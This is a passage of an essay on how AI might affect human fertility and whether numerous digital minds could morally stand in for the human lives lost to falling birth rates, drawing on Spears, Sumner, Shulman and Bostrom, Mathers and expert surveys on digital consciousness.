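AI might also raise or lower fertility, which would change the demographic dates. One hope is that robots will raise it by making childcare easier. Spears told Hear This Idea that he would expect more births if AI removed all the hassle of having a child, but he doesn't see this happening soon. Birth rates fell even as washing machines, dishwashers and infant formula made parenting easier. He thinks even a machine that spared women pregnancy altogether might change little. His own family went through three miscarriages, but would have stopped at two children even if having them had been effortless.

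Daniel Hess, a researcher who campaigns for higher birth rates, thinks AI is more likely to reduce them than raise them. In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, he worries that AI will take entry-level office jobs, leaving young people, especially men, poorer and less attractive as partners. He also expects some people to prefer AI companions, which are always patient and require nothing in return. He accepts that AI might improve matchmaking, but notes that no robot can yet replace a babysitter.

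Hess's evidence is mostly from earlier technologies. For example, birth rates fell in Brazil as television spread, perhaps because soap operas showed small families. That makes the companion argument plausible, since chatbots take up the same evenings, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be. The argument about jobs is harder to judge. Spears points out that women who win a lottery don't have more children afterward than women who play and lose, so money alone seems to matter little. But people who lose a job also lose status and a settled future, and the lottery comparison doesn't test whether those losses affect birth rates.

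The economist Scott Sumner doubts that anyone can forecast fertility once AI dominates the economy. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, he imagines a world where robots do almost all the work and everyone lives like a billionaire. People might be too busy enjoying themselves to have children, or large families might become their main source of meaning. Sumner has no idea which would happen, and he counts this as the middle scenario, which does not involve superintelligence. He notes that even ordinary forecasts have gone badly wrong. China's birth rate fell sharply before the one-child policy began in 1980 and rose after it started.

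Sumner's argument weakens any projection to 2300, including those that end in a tiny population. But it isn't a reason to expect a recovery, and most of the last century's labour-saving inventions came as birth rates were falling. Yango's model, one of the few attempts at an estimate, predicts only a modest rise.

### Acting early or waiting

Given this uncertainty, Spears argues for starting early. He told Hear This Idea that raising fertility would take generations, and that no policy of the next few decades would have much effect on its own. But if this generation made parenting easier, and the next did the same, people might eventually choose larger families. Geruso and Spears add an argument from the demographer Wolfgang Lutz and his colleagues that once a society organises itself around small families, fertility may be hard to raise again. On this view, higher birth rates are insurance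 against AI failing to arrive, and efforts to raise them must begin before we know whether it will.

History offers some support for acting before low fertility becomes a habit, but little reason to expect success. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show, in *Transcript of EP 213*, that elites in ancient Greece and Rome complained openly about low fertility and never fixed it. He thinks large enough payments to parents would work, and that governments could borrow the money at no risk to themselves. Presumably the children's taxes would repay the debt, which is unlikely if AI takes their jobs before they start work. Sumner has the opposite worry about public finances. He thinks governments shouldn't budget as though AI were certain to make everyone rich, because that would be like counting on a lottery win.

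The best argument for waiting comes from Geruso and Spears themselves. They argue that lower birth rates cannot help with climate change, because fertility changes population too slowly for a problem that must be solved within decades. The same delay applies to research. A child born in 2027 would start a scientific career around 2055, fifteen years after Erdil's median date for full automation. More births now would add useful researchers only if AI took much longer than he expects.

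Waiting until 2040 to see what AI can do would also do fairly little harm by comparison. If starting fourteen years later delays the recovery in fertility by fourteen years, the final population in the 1.66 scenario would be about 9% smaller, or roughly 750 million fewer people out of 8 billion. If the chance that AI fails is 5–10%, the expected loss is 40 to 75 million people alive at any one time. That is still a large number, and it could be larger given the Lutz argument. But avoiding the loss requires a policy that works, and Geruso and Spears say nobody has found one.

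Spears asks for research into why birth rates fall and a public discussion of whether to stabilise the population, which would cost much less than a programme of payments. He says that anyone who treats his argument as support for a particular bill is confused or trying to confuse people. He compares the present state of the subject with climate science sixty years ago, when researchers still had a great deal to learn and there was little to legislate. The research and discussion are worth doing whatever happens with AI. A costly attempt to raise births for the sake of future research is harder to justify before 2040 or so.

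The 5–10% discount applies only to people's value as producers, because it assumes that the missing people matter only if AI fails. If their lives would have been good for them, their absence is a loss even if AI succeeds, and the loss from fourteen years of delay is the full 750 million.

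## Moral argument and expert opinion: can digital minds stand in for human lives?

Digital minds might have lives as good as those of the 750 million missing people, and there could be far more of them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains how such minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime.

### How digital minds could outnumber people

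Raising a human adult takes about twenty years, whereas a computer can copy software in minutes, and the copy of an adult mind is an adult from the start. The main constraint is hardware, which companies can keep building as long as the work of digital minds pays for it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a million digital minds exist and their number doubles every year. They would pass ten billion after about 13 years, and in less than 15 they would outnumber the 26 billion humans still to be born in the 1.66 scenario. After 36 years, more of them would be alive at once than MacAskill's 50 million billion future human lives. That many minds would need nearly six times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, even if each used only 20 watts, about as much as a human brain. Growth at this rate would therefore have to stop within a few decades, but by then humans would be a tiny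 minority.

Digital minds might also need fewer resources than humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 months of digital life in total. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers complains that they offer little evidence about these resource needs.

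A rough check suggests that 120 to 1 is physically possible but a long way off. The average person accounts for about 2,400 watts of the world's energy use, so the ratio requires a digital mind that runs on 20 watts. Human brains use about that much, but today's computers would need much more. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an estimate that a humanlike mind needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. One high-end AI chip can do roughly that many, but it draws 700 watts or more. On these numbers, the ratio today would be about three to one.

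Digital minds could also think faster than people. Shulman and Bostrom expect that, with enough hardware, humanlike minds could run at least thousands of times faster. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. But doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware, so higher speed mainly gives each mind more experience per year and does little to increase the total that a given stock of chips can produce.

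Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They suggest that, besides fast copying, low living costs and speed, a digital mind could become one through more frequent or more intense pleasure, preferences that are stronger or easier to satisfy, more goods such as knowledge and friendship, or a more efficient size of mind.

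Mathers objects that fast copying doesn't belong on this list. If each digital mind needs as many resources as a human to live equally well, a billion of them would produce more well-being than a million humans, but only by using a thousand times the resources. He is right that this is a different kind of advantage. Digital minds that outnumber humans would have most of the world's well-being, but their numbers are no reason to spend resources on another digital mind instead of a child.

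Digital minds are also harder to count than people. Shulman and Bostrom admit that an exact copy of a mind might not be a new person. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If that is wrong, a trillion identical copies might add very little. Companies might also delete old minds whenever a better version came out, so a count of minds created could include many very short lives.

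### Does it follow that human births don't matter?

Shulman and Bostrom don't discuss falling human fertility in their paper, but one reader in an online discussion of Geruso and Spears's chapter suggested that AI "might itself count as population in whatever sense matters". Whether AI counts depends on why population matters.

On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so adding good lives improves it. Suppose there are a trillion digital minds and eight billion humans, all with equally good lives. Humans would have about 0.8% of the world's well-being, and if their number fell to one billion, the total would fall by only 0.7%. But there would be seven billion fewer good lives, which on the total view is exactly as bad as it would be in a world without digital minds, because the value of a good life doesn't depend on how many others there are.

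Someone who holds the total view and expects a future with a trillion digital minds should worry about how those minds fare before worrying about birth rates. Making a trillion digital lives 1% better would add more well-being than the whole human population has.

The total view can even count against human births if people and digital minds compete for the same resources. At an energy ratio of 120 to 1, the energy for one human life could support 120 digital lives of the same length. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that a simple utilitarian would give all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once people were no longer useful.

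On person-affecting views, morality concerns making people better off and gives no reason to create more people. A child who is never conceived therefore loses nothing, on these views, and there is no loss for digital minds to make up for. With or without AI, birth rates would matter only through their effects on people who will exist anyway, such as pensioners who need nurses.

Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict person-affecting view would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change, which most people would find hard to accept. Mathers thinks this reply conflates two claims. The first is that an act can be good only if it makes some particular person better off. Climate policy is a problem for this claim because it changes which people are born and still seems worth doing. The second is that creating happy people is morally neutral. Someone can reject the first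 claim and still accept the second, and the second is enough to deny that missing births are a loss. So the climate example doesn't settle whether depopulation is bad in itself.

Many people who think creating happy lives is morally neutral still think it wrong to create miserable ones. For them, digital minds are mainly a risk. Shulman and Bostrom also describe views on which the future must contain enough happiness to outweigh its suffering. On these views, good human lives could partly offset large-scale suffering among digital minds, though eight billion good lives would offset little of the suffering in a trillion bad ones.

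Other people value humanity as such, including its families, languages and traditions. On this view, digital minds can't replace humans, except perhaps for detailed simulations of human brains. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning about their own kind to justify racial oppression. Their warning is a good reason not to mistreat digital minds, but people can want humanity to continue without mistreating anyone. A greater problem with the view is that it gives little guidance on how many humans there should be. A few hundred million people could keep most of what its supporters value, although many smaller languages would probably disappear. The view gives a strong reason to prevent extinction and a weaker one to prevent a fall from eight billion people to one billion.

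Spears's position is closest to the total view. An interviewer on Hear This Idea asked him what would be left of the case for people if AI took over research. He replied that there are no good experiences without somebody to have them, and that a depopulating world would have fewer hugs and nice cups of coffee. But he also said that if AI turns out to be good at enjoying things in a morally relevant way, "then great". So his view allows digital minds to replace people, if they are conscious.

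### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about digital minds in February and March 2025. Most worked on digital minds, AI, philosophy or related subjects, and seven were professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

The median estimates were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create one. The median estimates that someone will have created one were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

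Caviola and Saad then asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how fast the total welfare capacity of digital minds would grow. The median answers were two years to match a million humans, five years to match a billion and ten years to match a trillion. Going from a million to a trillion in eight years means doubling about every five months. One reason to expect such fast growth is that training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that trained the first digital mind could soon run thousands or millions of copies. Some participants expected much slower growth, which raised the mean time to match a billion humans to 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

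Participants mostly expected many ordinary digital minds rather than super-beneficiaries. Their median estimate was that minds with more than a thousand times a human's welfare capacity would account for only 7.5% of digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind. Mathers's distinction therefore matters, because the experts expected digital minds to dominate by outnumbering people.

They disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives. On a seven-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, the median answer was one step above neutral, but 20% of those who answered expected negative welfare overall. Developers might design digital minds to enjoy their work, or might treat them as tools and never notice their suffering. If digital minds had bad lives on balance, then on the total view adding more of them would make the world worse, and they couldn't stand in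 for good human lives.

The sample probably leans towards people who take digital minds seriously, since most participants reported some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or the online community LessWrong. The seven forecasters' median probability of digital minds by 2040 was only 15%, compared with about 50% for both the AI experts and the digital-minds researchers. Seven people are too few to show much, but the gap is large.

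Results from other surveys are mixed. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked 247 people recruited through two consciousness conferences which groups include some conscious members. Only 39% chose future AI systems and 6% chose current ones, according to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026). These figures measure something different from the median of 90%, although they seem to show far more scepticism. Respondents who thought conscious AI possible but unlikely may well have left the box unticked, and the question had no option for people who were unsure.

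A larger survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults found median estimates of a 25–30% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034, according to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026). Caviola and Saad note that both groups' median estimates reached 50% in 2050, the same year as in their own survey. So their survey's unusual sample may not have distorted the dates very much, although AI researchers have no special expertise in consciousness.

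More capable AI won't necessarily settle the matter. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that science can't currently determine whether AI has subjective experience, partly because the science of consciousness is unsettled even for humans. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a statistical model that weighs evidence for consciousness under different theories. The evidence favoured consciousness strongly in chickens and very strongly in humans, and it counted against consciousness in today's language models, but not decisively. The world could therefore contain trillions of AI systems before anyone knows whether any of them feel anything.

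### If digital minds are not conscious

One response to doubt about digital consciousness is to multiply the number of possible digital minds by the probability that they are conscious. With a trillion possible minds and a 10% probability, the expected number of conscious digital minds is 100 billion, still far more than the number of humans. By this reasoning, human numbers would seem unimportant even to someone who thinks digital consciousness is unlikely.

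But 100 billion is not a likely outcome. If the minds share a design, they are probably all conscious or all unconscious. The table shows both cases and assumes that every conscious mind has an equally good life.

| | Digital minds are conscious | Digital minds are not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Good lives with 8 billion humans | 1,008 billion | 8 billion |
| Good lives with 1 billion humans | 1,001 billion | 1 billion |
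| Loss from the smaller human population | 7 billion (0.7%) | 7 billion (88%) |

Depopulation destroys most of the world's value if digital minds are not conscious, because humans then carry nearly all of it, but only a small part if they are conscious. On the total view, the absolute loss is seven billion lives in either case, so doubt about whether digital minds are conscious doesn't reduce it.

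Someone whose only goal is to maximise expected well-being would still prioritise digital minds if there were a 10% chance that they are conscious. But many people would give up a lot to avoid a 90% chance of a future with hardly anyone in it to enjoy its wealth. For them, a large human population is insurance against that outcome, and it matters most when digital minds look likely to take over the economy before anyone understands consciousness.

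Even the optimistic experts' median estimates imply a 35% chance that nobody will have created a digital mind by 2100. Part of that 35% is the risk of a catastrophe, which participants often said could prevent digital minds, and which might also kill most humans. The chance that humanity survives without digital minds is therefore lower than 35%, but still well above zero.

### Living alongside digital minds

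If digital minds were instead conscious and numerous, the size of the human population would depend partly on what share of the world's resources people could keep. Shulman and Bostrom expect several threats to that share.

If companies keep making digital minds as long as each earns more than it costs to run, wages could fall to the cost of running one. If supporting a human costs 120 times as much, a year's pay would then support a person for about three days. People could raise children only if they owned property or someone else supported them.

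Governments might respond with a basic income for everyone. But if a trillion digital minds had an equal claim to it, a fixed budget would give each human less than 1% of what it would if only humans shared it. Mathers answers that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people extra benefits because they need more, and humans would need more than digital minds. This is a good answer to the worry about unequal treatment, but it doesn't solve the budget problem, because no government can promise a decent living to everyone in a population that doubles each year.

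Digital minds could also outvote people. If a trillion of them and eight billion humans each had one vote, humans would have 0.8% of the votes, and the digital majority could rewrite the laws on property and welfare.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect limits on copying. They point out that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, we would surely regulate that too. Governments could issue permits, require creators to set aside money for each new mind, or make people share their vote with their copies. Such limits need not restrict human parents, who reproduce too slowly to cause the same problems. But they would delay or prevent the huge digital population that is supposed to make human numbers irrelevant.

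As a compromise, Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world much richer.

Mathers finds the 90% figure poorly explained. He supposes it rests on the idea that extra wealth does little for people who already live very well, but notes that Bostrom once suggested that future humans might find expensive new ways to be much happier. A 0.01% share would also leave humanity poorer than it is now if the split happened before the economy had grown more than ten-thousandfold. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman mention a much larger minimum of perhaps 10% for existing humanity, though they hold this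 more tentatively than the idea that everyone should have a fantastically good life. They add that the total view values well-being equally wherever and whenever it occurs, so its share could mostly come from distant galaxies.

If the world economy grew to a million times its current size, for example, even 0.01% of it would be a hundred times everything humanity has now, enough to support 800 billion people at today's average standard of living. With resources no longer limiting the human population, its size would probably depend on how many children people wanted.

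Birth rates have fallen as people have grown richer, so greater wealth may not reverse depopulation. Spears told Hear This Idea that AI might offer artificial ways to be happy that "still outcompete having children". A fixed share for humanity would also create no financial incentive to raise birth rates, since halving the population would double what each person received.

Longer lives might raise the human population more than higher birth rates would. Bostrom and Shulman say advanced AI could provide extreme longevity, among other things. Low fertility shrinks a population only because people die. If nobody died, the eight billion people alive today and the 26 billion born later in the 1.66 scenario would all still be alive, and the population would level off at about 34 billion. Accidents would eventually reduce that number, but far more slowly than old age does now.
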